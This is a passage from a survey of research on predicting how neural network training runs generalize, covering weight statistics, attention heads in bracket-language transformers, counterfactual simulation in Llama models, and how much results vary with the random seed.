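The two papers standardize their statistics differently, and this largely determines what a frontier developer could use. Hu and colleagues compare each checkpoint with the rest of the same run. Van der Wal and colleagues compare it with the same checkpoint in the other seeds, using the mean and standard deviation across all ten seeds. This works during training as long as the other runs have reached the same point, but a developer with a single frontier run can't calculate either number. Borrowing a state model from small runs doesn't remove the problem, because the large run's statistics still have to be standardized before they can be fed into the model.

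Comparing siblings also makes each run's values depend on the others. If eight of ten runs have the same norm and two have a higher one, the two outliers get a *z* of 2 and the eight normal runs get −0.5, however large the gap is. If the outliers drifted away during training, the normal runs would seem to drop by half a standard deviation even though their norms hadn't changed. Van der Wal and colleagues report that normal 410M runs move from state 2 to state 3 with drops of 0.42 to 0.50 in three statistics, including the *L*₂ norm. Some or all of that drop could come from the two failed runs moving the other way.

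At the smaller sizes, all ten runs changed state at nearly the same steps. This kind of standardization gives every statistic a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one across the ten seeds at every checkpoint. States that all the runs enter together therefore can't represent higher or lower values of a statistic, only differences in how the statistics vary together. This makes it hard to say what a small model's states mean when someone applies them to a larger model.

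Hu and colleagues' method needs no sibling runs for this step, but it needs a finished run or one with at least 1,000 checkpoints. Suppose a norm takes the values 10, 12, 14, 16 and 18 at the five checkpoints of a run. The third value equals the mean over the whole run, so its *z* is 0. A developer who has only the first three values would calculate a mean of 12 and a *z* of about 1.2 for the same checkpoint. A state model fitted on complete runs could then assign that checkpoint to the wrong state. The Pythia runs have only 154 checkpoints each, so the mean and standard deviation would keep changing until the end of the run.

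A developer could avoid this by fixing the scale early, for instance with the mean and standard deviation of the first few hundred checkpoints, and fitting the state model on small runs standardized the same way. Neither paper tests this. This method would also miss some unusual runs, because a run whose norm was always twice that of its siblings would have the same standardized values as its siblings.

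Naik, Nguyen and Singh (2026), in *Predicting Deep Neural Network Training Outcomes from Early Training Telemetry*, divide the change in a run's weight norm by the norm at the start. A developer can compute this ratio at any point in a run. The researchers trained 23,788 small image classifiers for 15 epochs each. Unlike the regressions on training maps, their predictor forecast a run's final accuracy before the run ended. It used the run's settings and first five epochs, and explained between 92% and 99% of the variation in final accuracy on runs it had not seen.

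Most of that success came from the loss and accuracy curves and the settings, such as the learning rate. Adding the growth of the weight norm and a measure of noise in the gradients (the directions in which training adjusts the weights) to the curves raised *R*² by 0.005 to 0.06. Each forecast used data from only one run, but the predictor had been trained on thousands of others. On a different dataset it still ranked runs fairly well, but its errors in absolute accuracy could be large. For ResNet18, the average error rose from 3.8 to 31.3 percentage points. No two runs had the same settings but different seeds, so the study can't show whether the method can tell such runs apart.

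Städeli, Meynent and colleagues (2026), in *Nowcasting Future Performance for Population Pruning in Survival-of-the-Fittest Training*, come closer to testing that. They used weight statistics from unfinished image classifiers to decide which runs to stop, with predictors fitted on other, completed runs. Two of their nine collections each contained 1,000 networks that differed only in seed. These two were among six collections of small convolutional networks. Across those six, keeping the runs with the best current accuracy already retained one within about half a percentage point of the best, and no predictor improved on that by more than 0.13 points. Weight statistics helped much more where the networks also differed in width or architecture settings. Städeli and colleagues point out that the statistics may partly have revealed those settings, which a developer already knows.

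Developers of large models already compare a run with itself when they watch for instability. *K2-V2* (2025), a report on an open language model, counts a jump in the loss as a spike if its *z* exceeds 5, relative to typical values from the run's own successful trajectory. This trajectory leaves out the stretches that engineers abandoned when they restarted training after some failures. Smaller models might also provide a baseline for the loss. *K2-Horizon* (2026) reports that four models with between 3.7 and 36 billion weights followed nearly identical loss curves after normalization, when the developers scaled the models' settings together.

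Weight statistics have no such common scale yet. *Spectral Alignment as Predictor of Loss Explosion in Neural Network Training* (Qiu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) compares stable and failing runs of two small language models. A spectral norm of 7.5 was healthy in one model, but a norm of about 2.5 preceded a failure in the other. The paper concludes that an operator with only one run can't reliably tell from this norm whether the run is in trouble.

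Their alternative measures the angle between each input to a layer and the direction that the layer's weights amplify most. In healthy training, some inputs in a batch point along that direction and others against it, so the average cosine of these angles is near zero. If nearly all of them point the same way, the layer has stopped distinguishing between inputs. In one failing run, this shift was clear by step 6,671, while the spectral norm looked abnormal only around step 8,000 and the loss exploded around step 11,000. A developer could check for the shift in a single frontier run, because the reference value of zero doesn't depend on model size. The method has worked on two kinds of failure, in models with at most about half a billion weights. It detects runs that are about to break down, so a run that trains smoothly but learns a shortcut would probably pass.

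### Unusual weights and unusual behaviour

A network can have an unusual weight norm without behaving unusually. *Data-Free Metrics Don't Work* (Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Dahlqvist, 2026) gives a short proof for a two-layer network whose hidden units replace negative values with zero. If all the weights in the first layer are multiplied by 10 and all those in the second are divided by 10, the hidden units' outputs become ten times larger, the second layer shrinks them back, and the network computes exactly the same function. But the first layer's norm is now ten times what it was and the second layer's is a tenth, so if the two were equal before, their average is about five times higher. A larger factor raises the average further, without limit, and still leaves the function unchanged.

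This means we can't read a network's rule directly from its norms, but norms could still be useful for comparing runs trained with the same recipe. Nobody rescales the layers of a real run in this way, and runs with the same recipe tend to end up with similar scales, so an unusual norm can be a sign of unusual training, as it was in the modular addition runs. This relationship depends on the recipe, and a developer would have to establish it again after changing the optimizer or the architecture.

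Researchers also disagree about subtler statistics. *Why Heavy-Tailed Weight Spectra Predict Model Quality* (2026) argues that the shape of the distribution of singular values, especially the number of very large ones, strongly predicts how good a model is, and offers a theoretical explanation. Mason-Williams and colleagues tested a common measure of this shape on 100 small networks trained to recognize digits. When they reset a single layer to its values from before training, many networks stayed accurate even though the measure moved far outside the range that supposedly marks a well-trained layer. In other cases, replacing a layer with random values ruined the network, but the measure still indicated good quality. This is strong evidence against using the measure to judge the quality of an arbitrary network, but it may still correlate with quality among networks trained in the usual way.

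This dispute is about overall quality, which was almost equal across the hundred BERT models. A direct test would be to compute the 14 statistics for those models and see whether they predict HANS scores, but neither Hu and colleagues nor van der Wal and colleagues did this. The closest experiment, by Hu and colleagues, used five of the MultiBERTs, which are copies of BERT that other researchers pretrained from scratch with different seeds. The average weight first fell in two of the runs and rose in the other three, before all five reached about the same value. The training map therefore split into two paths, while the pretraining loss fell at roughly the same rate in every run.

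A developer would hope to find this kind of difference, because it does not show up in the loss. Hu and colleagues note that the MultiBERTs vary considerably in gender bias and in how well they adapt to new tasks, and suggest that the two paths may correspond to different behaviour on unfamiliar data. They did not test this, and five runs would have been too few to settle it. Even if the paths were unrelated to behaviour, the two runs on one path would both outscore the other three by chance one time in ten.

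## Can attention patterns reveal how a model will treat unseen inputs?

Attention patterns show which parts of a particular input a network draws on, so they could reveal more about the rule it follows than weight statistics, which describe the network without reference to any input.

A transformer, the kind of network behind current language models, splits its input into tokens and processes them in layers. Each layer contains several attention heads. At every position, a head gives each token so far a weight, with the weights adding up to one, and passes on a mixture of information from those tokens in proportion to their weights. These weights are the head's attention pattern for that input, and anyone who has the model can record them while it runs on ordinary data.

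In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) tested whether attention patterns on familiar inputs predict which rule a model will follow on unfamiliar ones. They trained 270 small transformers to accept or reject strings of brackets.

### Counting or nesting

Under the counting rule, a string is acceptable if it has as many opening brackets as closing ones. The nesting rule also requires every closing bracket to have an earlier opening bracket as its partner. Let *d*(*j*) be the number of opening brackets minus the number of closing brackets among the first *j*. For a string of length *n*, the rules are:

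- counting: *d*(*n*) = 0
- nesting: *d*(*n*) = 0, and *d*(*j*) ≥ 0 for every *j*

The following string separates them:

| Position *j* | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bracket | ( | ) | ) | ( | ) | ( |
| *d*(*j*) | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |

The string has three opening and three closing brackets and *d* ends at 0, so it passes the counting rule. But the closing bracket at position 3 has no partner before it, so *d* falls to −1 there and again at position 5, and the string fails the nesting rule.

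The training data contained no strings with equal counts but improper nesting. Half the examples satisfied both rules, like `(())`, and half satisfied neither, like `()))`, so a model could get every example right with either rule. MNLI, by contrast, included some examples that contradict the word-overlap shortcut. For the unfamiliar data, the researchers generated 1,000 strings with equal counts but improper nesting. They scored the models by the nesting rule, so a model gets 100% if it rejects all of these strings and 0% if it accepts them all.

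The models had one, two or three layers, two or four heads per layer, and one of three levels of weight decay, a setting that shrinks the weights towards zero during training. For each of these 18 combinations, the researchers used five seeds for the initial weights and three for the data order, which gave 18 seed ensembles of 15 siblings each. The models had between 53,000 and 153,000 weights. Training all of them, along with some comparison networks, took about 25 hours on an H100 chip, or about $50 at the rental price in Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4.

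Every model reached at least 99% accuracy on familiar strings. On the unfamiliar ones, 66 models scored exactly 0% and 28 scored at least 90%. Another 18 accepted any string that began with an opening bracket, which gave them a score of about 55%. This first-bracket rule would wrongly accept half of the unacceptable strings in the training data, so the 18 models evidently used something else on familiar strings. Li and colleagues suspect that the rule is left over from early training and that the models learned to override it only on familiar data. A forecaster who considered only counting and nesting would have mispredicted all 18 models.

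The scores only partly support the researchers' conclusion that models fall into distinct categories according to the rule they follow. There are two peaks, one near 0% and a smaller one near 90%, but about 130 of the 180 models with two or three layers scored between 10% and 90%, and only three models rejected every unfamiliar string.

### How depth, weight decay and the seed affect the rule

Depth and weight decay had the largest effects. One-layer models never learned nesting. Two-layer models tended to learn it, and only 2% of them scored under 20%. Three-layer models varied the most. Weight decay made counting more common in models with one or three layers and nesting more common in models with two. All the one-layer models with weight decay learned to count, and the first-bracket rule appeared only in one-layer models without weight decay. The number of heads per layer made no significant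 difference.

So a developer can't assume that a deeper model will favour nesting more, or that stronger weight decay will always favour the same rule. It's also harder to choose the depth of a small replica. Architecture can matter even more. *Twin Studies of Factors in OOD Generalization* (Li, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2024), an earlier paper on the same transformers, compared them with LSTMs, an older type of network that reads a sequence one token at a time. The LSTMs consistently learned the nesting rule.

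Transformers trained with the same settings still differed greatly depending on the seed. Changing only the initial weights had about as large an effect as changing only the data order, and the largest differences exceeded 90 percentage points. As with the BERT models, ordinary test results did not reveal these differences.

### Heads that track the nesting

Each model gives its answer at a marker after the last bracket, so the researchers examined how much weight each head assigns from that marker to each bracket. They call position *j* a violation if *d*(*j*) is negative. In the example string, positions 3 and 5 are violations.

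Suppose a head gives the six brackets weights of 0.05, 0.08, 0.25, 0.06, 0.30 and 0.07, and the rest of its attention goes to the start and end markers. A threshold of 0.2 separates the violations from the other brackets, so the head tracks violations on this string. A head also tracks violations if it gives every violation less weight than every other bracket. Formally, a head tracks violations on a string if there is a threshold *t* > 0 such that the weight on bracket *j* is at least *t* exactly when *d*(*j*) < 0, or exactly when *d*(*j*) ≥ 0. A head is hierarchical if it tracks violations in either way on at least 80% of the strings that contain both violations and other positions.

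In the familiar data, both rules reject every string with a violation. A model that only counts has no obvious need to mark where *d* went negative, so a head that does this is a plausible sign of nesting. None of the hierarchical heads were in a first layer. A first-layer head can use only the individual brackets and their positions, because no earlier layer has computed a running count. This may explain why the one-layer models never learned to nest.

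Li and colleagues predicted that a model would follow the nesting rule if it had at least one attention head that was hierarchical on familiar data. Among the 180 models with two or three layers, 96% of those predicted to follow the rule did so. The prediction missed 32% of the models that followed the rule, which apparently do so in another way. The researchers counted a model as following the rule if it rejected more than half of the unfamiliar strings, so many of the correct predictions were for models that followed it only loosely.

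Depth and weight decay could produce such a link on their own by making both the heads and the rule more common in the same models, so the researchers compared models with the same depth and weight decay. Among models with two or more layers, in every group with scores both above and below 50%, the median score of the models without a hierarchical head was at or below the bottom quartile of the models with one. Of these groups, the paper reports a statistically significant difference only for three-layer models with the weaker weight decay, but it also reports one for several larger groupings.

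They also tested predictions on models held out of the analysis. The table gives the AUROC, the probability that a predictor ranks a randomly chosen nesting model above a randomly chosen non-nesting one. Random guessing would give an AUROC of 0.5.

| Predictor | Random models held out | One whole setting held out |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical head | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Five attention statistics | 0.88 | 0.75 |
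| Depth, heads per layer and weight decay | 0.95 | 0.54 |

The five statistics are simple measures, such as the largest weight and the share of attention on the last tenth of the string. None of them refers to nesting. The researchers fitted a standard classifier to these statistics.

When the held-out models were chosen at random, the training settings alone predicted the rule better than attention did. A developer already knows the settings, so they would not have needed attention patterns for a rough forecast. But siblings share their settings, and the right-hand column is much closer to the problem of telling siblings apart. For that column, the researchers held out all 30 models with a particular depth and weight decay, and differences in the settings became almost useless for prediction. The hierarchical heads still did clearly better than chance, but with an AUROC of 0.73, a prediction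 about any one run could easily be wrong.

### Some predictive heads suppress the rule

To check whether the heads cause the behaviour they predict, Li and colleagues used ablation, which means disabling part of a network to see what changes. They forced every head in a model to spread its attention equally over all earlier tokens. Earlier theoretical work had shown that a transformer can check nesting with uniform attention, so this ablation does not rule out the nesting rule.

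The effect depended on the kind of hierarchical head. Violation-detecting heads always put more weight on violations. When the researchers ablated models with these heads, the models followed the nesting rule less, as expected if the heads helped to implement it. Sign-matching heads put more weight on violations if *d* is negative at the end of the string, and more weight on the other brackets otherwise. Ablating models with these heads made them follow the nesting rule more, so the heads had been interfering with the rule even though their presence predicted that a model would follow it. Disabling one head at a time, or replacing its attention with its average pattern, gave the same result.

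Of the models with hierarchical heads on familiar data, 81% had only sign-matching heads, 9% had only violation-detecting heads and 8% had both. The researchers suggest that sign-matching heads are either a side effect of learning to nest or a useful mechanism that malfunctions on unfamiliar strings.

The result is less useful to a forecaster than it sounds, because the researchers sorted the heads by their behaviour on the unfamiliar strings. When they sorted the heads by behaviour on familiar strings instead, ablating either kind tended to reduce nesting. The two sortings differ because heads can change roles. About 23% of the heads that were hierarchical on familiar data no longer met the definition on unfamiliar data, and 25% of sign-matching heads became violation detectors.

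None of this prevents a developer from using the correlation, since a head can predict a rule without causing it, but it does make the correlation harder to trust in a new setting. If the head helps implement nesting, there is some reason to expect the correlation to hold under a different training recipe. If the head is only a side effect, a different recipe might produce either the head or the rule without the other.

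A developer also could not find out which heads matter for unfamiliar inputs by ablating them on familiar data. Ablation reduced accuracy on familiar data by only 0.6% on average but had large effects on unfamiliar strings, and the two effects had a correlation of only 0.24. The models may contain backup mechanisms that compensate for the damage on familiar inputs but fail on unfamiliar ones.

Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) describe a related problem in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*. They trained transformers on a language with 20 types of bracket, then simplified the information that determines where a head attends. Reducing this information to four dimensions left the predictions almost unchanged on familiar bracket structures but made them considerably worse on new ones. Another simplification, which put all of a head's attention on one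 token, did slightly better than the original model on deeper nesting. An explanation that fits a model's behaviour on familiar inputs can therefore suggest that the model will generalize better or worse than it does.

### Little evidence for early prediction

Li and colleagues also found that models tended to reject the unfamiliar strings early in training. This was probably because the rejected strings in the training data were much more varied than the accepted ones. The early behaviour looks like nesting, but it rarely lasted. Many one-layer models then seemed to follow the first-bracket rule for a while before they settled on counting.

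Models that ended up counting could settle on that rule as soon as they had mastered the training data, while those that ended up nesting often settled long afterwards. This delay resembles the grokking seen in modular addition, except that here accuracy on familiar held-out strings was already nearly perfect. Only 53% of the transformers settled at a score of at most 20% or at least 80% before training ended. A developer who tested a checkpoint just after it had mastered the familiar data could easily have misidentified a model that would later nest.

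Attention patterns would be especially useful if hierarchical heads appeared before the change in behaviour. The paper doesn't test whether they do, because it uses the heads as predictors only in finished models. The experiment would take little compute, since the entire population took about a day to train on one chip.

### From a population to a single model

This is the easiest method to apply to a single run among those that depend on siblings. The 80% threshold is fixed in advance, so a developer can look for a hierarchical head by running one model on ordinary inputs, without a partner model or a baseline from other runs. The other runs are needed only as labelled examples, to establish what having such a head predicts.

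Attention patterns also have the same format in every transformer. For an input of *n* tokens, a head produces an *n* × *n* table of weights, whatever the model's size. *Automated Attention Pattern Discovery at Scale in Large Language Models* (2026) used this shared format to train networks to reconstruct partly hidden attention patterns. When tested on patterns from a single language model, networks trained on patterns from different models in the same family often had similar errors.

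However, a shared format doesn't guarantee a shared meaning. Li and colleagues repeated their study on 79 language models that turned English statements into questions. The models had about 19 million weights each and the same settings, but different seeds. Given "My dog does like the ravens that do dance", a model had to produce "Does my dog like the ravens that do dance?" It could move either the first auxiliary verb or the main clause's auxiliary to the front. The two rules give different results for "My dog who doesn't sing does dance", where the first auxiliary is "doesn't" and the main clause's auxiliary is "does".

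Hierarchical heads from the bracket task have no direct equivalent here, so the researchers defined a new type. A head qualifies if it is in the first three of the model's six layers and puts more than 0.2 of its attention on the main auxiliary in at least 80% of familiar sentences. Of the 79 models, 59 had such a head, and 76% of those followed the main-auxiliary rule on unfamiliar sentences. Of all the models that followed the rule, 85% had such a head.

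These figures imply that about 53 of the 79 models followed the main-auxiliary rule. Predicting that rule for every model would have been right about 67% of the time, and using the head would have raised this to about 72%. On held-out models, the AUROC was 0.76, close to the 0.73 for brackets with a whole setting held out. The signal among sibling models is therefore real but too weak for a confident forecast about one model.

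The link would also have been hard to work out without the other runs. In the familiar sentences, the main auxiliary is always the first auxiliary too, so attention to it fits both rules. The researchers had to compare many finished models to learn which rule the pattern was evidence for. Ablating these heads had almost no effect on which rule the models followed, so causal tests would not have revealed the link either.

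The method has limited practical use within a single task. The researchers needed unfamiliar inputs on which the rules disagree to establish the link, and, as with HANS, a developer who has such inputs can test a finished model on them directly. Attention patterns would be more useful if a link found in one group of models also held for another model or task that has no such test yet. The two experiments don't show this, because each used its own definition of a head and its own population of models. Li and colleagues expect the analysis to become harder in larger models, where individual heads have less distinct roles and random variation has less influence.

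Other work links a model's internals to how well it generalizes, but the measurements are harder to interpret for a single model. *Understanding the Surprising Generalization Properties of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) compared 52 models for tabular data and found a correlation of 0.54 between how similar two models' attention patterns were and how well the pair performed on held-out datasets. Like a loss barrier, this measurement requires a second model. Banerjee, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2026), in *Can Circuit Alignment Predict OOD Generalization?*, compared circuits, the parts of a network that carry out a particular computation. Across 48 image classifiers, their score had a rank correlation of 0.88 with accuracy on unfamiliar images. But the classifiers differed in architecture, training objective or regularization, so the result doesn't show that the score can distinguish models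 that differ only in their training seed.

### Predicting one answer at a time

In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) predict whether one language model will answer a particular question correctly. This is a different target from that of the many-seed methods, and predicting it doesn't require sibling models. Most of their experiments used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a Meta model with eight billion weights. The tasks included naming the country of a city and deciding whether a price falls within a range. The researchers created unfamiliar versions by changing details that shouldn't affect the answer, such as the language, the spelling or the currency symbol.

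Their best method, counterfactual simulation, starts with an account of how the model solves the task. For the city task, the account is that the model represents the country in its internal state and uses it to write the answer. The researchers find the part of the state that represents the country by swapping parts of the state between questions the model answers correctly and checking whether the answers change accordingly.

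Suppose the model then answers "Peru" to a question about Cusco in an unusual format. The researchers copy the part of its state that should represent the country into runs on ordinary questions about other cities. If those runs also answer "Peru", the usual mechanism seems to be working, and the method predicts that the original answer is correct. If they don't, the model may have reached its answer by a less reliable route. With *k* ordinary runs, the score is:

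score = (number of runs that now give the model's original answer) / *k*

Counterfactual simulation gave the best predictions in eight of ten unfamiliar conditions. In one series of city questions, the model's accuracy ranged from 72% to 89% depending on which country the prompt's examples came from. Between the easiest and hardest versions, the best AUROC from the model's confidence fell from 0.93 to 0.74, while counterfactual simulation stayed at 0.93. The advantage was smaller on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, where researchers understand only part of the mechanism. When the questions included a misleading extra option, simulation reached an AUROC of 0.81, compared with 0.77 for confidence.

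Instead of sibling models, Huang and colleagues need labelled inputs and a causal account of the task. The inputs are easy to get, because one model can answer thousands of questions. For most tasks, they located the mechanism with 1,024 questions that the model had answered correctly, and simulation needed no examples of mistakes. The causal account is much harder to get. They took theirs from earlier work on each task, but a developer may not have one for the behaviour that matters most in a frontier model.

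Predicting whether a model will answer correctly is also different from predicting which generalization strategy it will use. In the bracket task, an answer is correct only relative to a chosen rule, and both rules give the right answer on all the training data. Counterfactual simulation checks whether a mechanism that works on familiar inputs still works on a new one, but it doesn't predict what the model will do across a whole class of inputs if that mechanism fails. A developer who had located separate mechanisms for counting and nesting could perhaps check which one was active on a given string, but neither paper tests this.

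The method also needs the unfamiliar input itself, so it can flag a doubtful answer when a question arrives but can't identify in advance which questions will cause trouble. Prediction from hierarchical heads needs only familiar data. Li and colleagues found that knowing a head's causal role on familiar inputs does little to predict its role on unfamiliar ones, while Huang and colleagues found that causal features gave the most robust predictions. These findings are easier to reconcile because Huang and colleagues test the mechanism again on every new input, so they don't have to assume that its role stays the same.

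They also applied counterfactual simulation to a 13-billion-weight model, using familiar city questions. It reached an AUROC of 0.88, compared with 0.65 for the model's confidence. They did not try it on a 70-billion-weight model because of the compute required. For a frontier developer, that would be a smaller obstacle than the lack of a causal account.

Tools that don't start from a causal account have been less successful at predicting how language models respond to changed inputs. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) collected unexpected behaviours of language models, tested how edits to the prompt affected them, and then asked AI agents to predict the results. Agents with tools for reading the models' internal activations did no better than agents that read only the transcript.

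## Do large runs still differ in what they learn?

Forecasting which rule a training run will learn is worthwhile only if the same run with a different seed could have learned another rule. The hundred BERT models and the bracket transformers show that small models can differ in this way. If these differences disappear as models grow, a frontier developer loses little by having only one run, because any other seed would have produced much the same model.

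The evidence is mixed, partly because some researchers measure loss while others measure individual answers or behaviour on unfamiliar inputs. A result about one of these is weak evidence about the others.

### Similar scores, different answers

Final loss still depends very little on the seed in models with a few billion weights, except when runs diverge. *Do Orthogonality Constraints Help Language-Model Training Beyond Sphere Optimization?* (2026) compares training methods at up to 3.1 billion weights, mostly with three seeds per setting. Losses varied little enough between seeds to rule out an improvement of more than 0.005 from one change at one training length. At 1.3 billion weights, however, one method converged with two seeds and diverged with the third.

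Individual answers vary more. Van der Wal and colleagues measured this in the PolyPythias runs with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement that two runs would reach by chance:

*κ* = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the share of questions on which two runs give the same answer, and *p*ₑ is the share expected by chance. On questions with four equally popular options, *p*ₑ is 0.25. A kappa of 0.7 then means the runs give the same answer on 77.5% of questions, and a kappa of 0.5 means 62.5%.

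The researchers compared each run's answers to multiple-choice questions with those of the seed-0 run of the same size. Agreement (kappa) peaked near 0.7 around step 1,000, fell to about 0.5 by step 10,000, and stayed there until the end of training. Runs of the same size with similar scores therefore gave noticeably different answers.

They also compared each checkpoint's answers with the final answers of the same run. This agreement kept rising until the end of training, so each run's answers were stabilizing, but sibling runs were not converging on the same answers.

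Two models can disagree even if they learned the same rule. If a model assigns almost equal probability to two options, a tiny change in its weights can flip its answer. Kappa counts this disagreement the same as one where two models confidently choose different options.

### Larger models become more alike late in training

A comparison of the models' probabilities avoids this problem. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are:

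KL(*p*, *q*) = Σ *p*(*s*) ln [*p*(*s*) / *q*(*s*)]

The sum covers every possible next token *s*. Suppose one model gives "cat" a probability of 0.9 and "dog" 0.1, while its sibling gives each 0.5. The divergence is 0.9 ln 1.8 + 0.1 ln 0.2, or about 0.37. It would be zero if both models gave the same probabilities.

The researchers averaged this over pairs of PolyPythias siblings and 4,662 tokens of text, and found four phases:

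| Training steps | What the models are learning | How siblings change |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 16 | very little; all tokens are about equally likely | hardly at all |
| 16 to 256 | how common each token is | quickly become more alike |
| 256 to 2,000 | how to use the preceding text | quickly become less alike |
| from 2,000 | how to use it better | slowly become more alike, except the smallest |

The loss fell throughout, even as sibling models became less alike, so they were all getting closer to the true probabilities but in different ways. Reliance on word frequencies also helps explain why kappa peaked so early, since models that rely mostly on them have few ways to differ.

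In the last phase, larger models became more alike faster than smaller ones did. The smallest models ended training about as far apart as they had started. Fehlauer and colleagues suggest that a model may need a certain size to learn stable probabilities. They found a similar pattern on BLiMP, a test of grammar, and also saw the last two phases in the MultiBERTs.

This is the clearest evidence that variation shrinks with size, but the largest models had only 410 million weights. The trend may be stronger than it looks. The comparison used seeds 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9, and seed 3 at 410 million weights was one of the two outliers with loss spikes. That run is in four of the ten possible pairs at that size, which probably makes the 410M models seem less alike than normal runs are.

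Agreement also varied widely between kinds of words, which the average doesn't show. Siblings agreed well on frequent tokens and on function words such as "the" and "of", but less on nouns, verbs and adjectives. On rare tokens, they ended further apart than they had been before training. Frequent tokens make up most of ordinary text, so siblings can become more alike on average while growing apart on unusual inputs, which are the ones that mainly interest a forecaster. The main test text also came from the Pile, which the models had trained on, so the trend doesn't show whether siblings would treat out-of-distribution text alike.

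### Siblings with three billion weights

The September 2026 paper *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* tests pre-pretraining, a short warm-up on artificial data, such as strings of brackets, before ordinary pretraining. For one mixture of training data, the researchers trained a larger model, with 3 billion weights, using three seeds, both with and without the warm-up. The scores below are averages over the second half of training.

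| | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten benchmarks, no warm-up | 54.3% | 54.0% | 54.5% |
| Effect of warm-up (points) | +1.9 | +1.9 | +1.7 |
| BLiMP, no warm-up | 79.7% | 80.2% | 81.3% |
| Effect of warm-up (points) | −0.3 | +0.1 | +0.9 |
| BLiMP, words like "ever", no warm-up | 58.5% | 66.1% | 66.5% |
| Effect of warm-up (points) | +6.5 | −3.0 | +3.9 |

The benchmark average and the benefit of the warm-up barely depend on the seed, but grammar results vary more. On BLiMP, which tests whether a model gives the grammatical sentence in each pair a higher probability, the warm-up seems to hurt slightly with one seed and help with the others.

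The spread can be wider for individual grammatical constructions. Words like "ever" need a suitable context, such as a negative one, so "Nobody has ever left" is grammatical and "Somebody has ever left" is not. Without the warm-up, the three siblings differed by eight points on these words. They differed by less than one point on agreement between determiners and nouns ("this dog", "these dogs"), where all scored at least 95%.

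Some of this difference comes from scores moving within each run. Between 84 and 100 billion tokens, the BLiMP score of another 3B run fell from 79.5% to 64.4%, while its average on the ten benchmarks rose from 56.8% to 59.1%. When a score moves this much, two siblings can differ only because of when researchers tested them. The averages in the table reduce this effect but don't remove it.

Smaller models gave much less consistent results with the same technique. In *Instability of LLM Pre-Pretraining*, Riazhskykh, Luu and Bojar (2026) trained models with 253 to 884 million weights on six European languages, with three seeds per setting. They measured how much sooner a model reached a given loss with the warm-up than without it. For the smallest models, the warm-up sped up training with all three seeds in 20 of 48 settings and slowed it with all three in six. In the other 22, it helped with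 some seeds but not others.

Size may not be the only reason the 3B results were steadier, because the experiments differed in other ways too. The 3B models trained on 21 billion tokens, compared with about 655 million for the smaller ones, and used batches of 512 sequences instead of 32. Larger batches make each training step less noisy, and the 3B paper gives this as a likely reason for its consistent results. The measures also differed. When the loss is falling slowly, a small difference in loss between seeds corresponds to many tokens of training, so it looks large when measured in tokens.

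### Ten runs with seven billion weights

Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, trained a larger ensemble of ten models with the architecture of Llama 2 7B, a Meta model with seven billion weights. Each was trained on 210 billion tokens in the same order, and only the initial weights differed.

| Benchmark | Questions | Mean score | Standard deviation across seeds (points) |
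|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (how a passage continues) | 10,042 | 70.1% | 0.12 |
| PIQA (physical common sense) | 1,838 | 76.9% | 0.39 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 1,165 | 39.7% | 0.87 |
| COPA (cause and effect) | 100 | 78.8% | 2.04 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 164 | 11.9% | 1.75 |
| MMLU (many academic subjects) | 14,042 | 25.9% | 0.49 |

The differences between seeds were largest on the two smallest tests and were generally well within the uncertainty from testing one model on a limited number of questions.

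Two runs with the same score can answer different questions correctly. The spread in scores gives a rough estimate of how often this happens. If errors on different questions are independent, the expected share of questions that exactly one of two runs gets right is 2*Ns*², where *N* is the number of questions and *s* is the standard deviation as a fraction. For ARC-Challenge, this gives 2 × 1,165 × 0.0087², or about 18%. Runs with nothing in common except their average score would differ on 48%. The 7B siblings therefore seem to have learned much, but not all, of the same material.

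This estimate depends heavily on the independence assumption, which clearly fails for MMLU. The formula gives 67% on that benchmark, which is impossible for models that are right only a quarter of the time. MMLU has four options per question, so these models were close to guessing. They may have favoured particular letters, which would make many of their answers right or wrong together.

The ten 7B runs' similar scores on MMLU and on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, mostly show that none of them had learned the skills yet. We can't tell from these scores whether all ten would have learned them at the same time. Madaan and colleagues trained a single 13-billion-weight model for longer on the same data, and its MMLU score jumped suddenly at around 800 billion tokens. The ten runs stopped at 210 billion, apparently before any such jump. They were also right on only 4% of GSM8K problems.

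None of the 13 benchmarks was designed to separate two rules that fit the same training data, as HANS does. Testing the ten models on inputs where such rules give different answers would take little compute, but according to van der Wal and colleagues, the checkpoints were not publicly available in 2025.

### Hundreds of addition models in two clusters

The strongest case that variation persists comes from small models trained with far more seeds. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2026) investigates why some abilities seem to appear suddenly as models grow. Researchers usually train one model at each size, so they can't tell a real jump from a lucky run.

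In their main experiment, Zhao and colleagues trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. The models wrote each answer backwards and received markers showing which digits belonged together, because earlier work had found that this helps transformers handle longer numbers. An answer counted as correct only if every digit was right. The researchers varied either the number of layers or the number of attention heads per layer, and trained 200 seeds at each size.

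At many sizes the results were bimodal. Some runs solved a large share of the longer problems and others solved almost none. The researchers counted a run as successful if its accuracy was above 20%. Average accuracy then depends on the share of successful runs, *q*, and on the average scores of the successful and failed runs, *a* and *b*:

average = *qa* + (1 − *q*)*b*

Suppose successful runs average 80% and failed runs 0%. If a slightly larger model raises *q* from 0.4 to 0.6, the average rises from 32% to 48%. But the most common result jumps from 0% to 80%, and someone who trains one model at each size could easily see the same jump. Something similar happened in the experiment, where the share of successful runs and their average score mostly rose gradually with size, but the most common score jumped.

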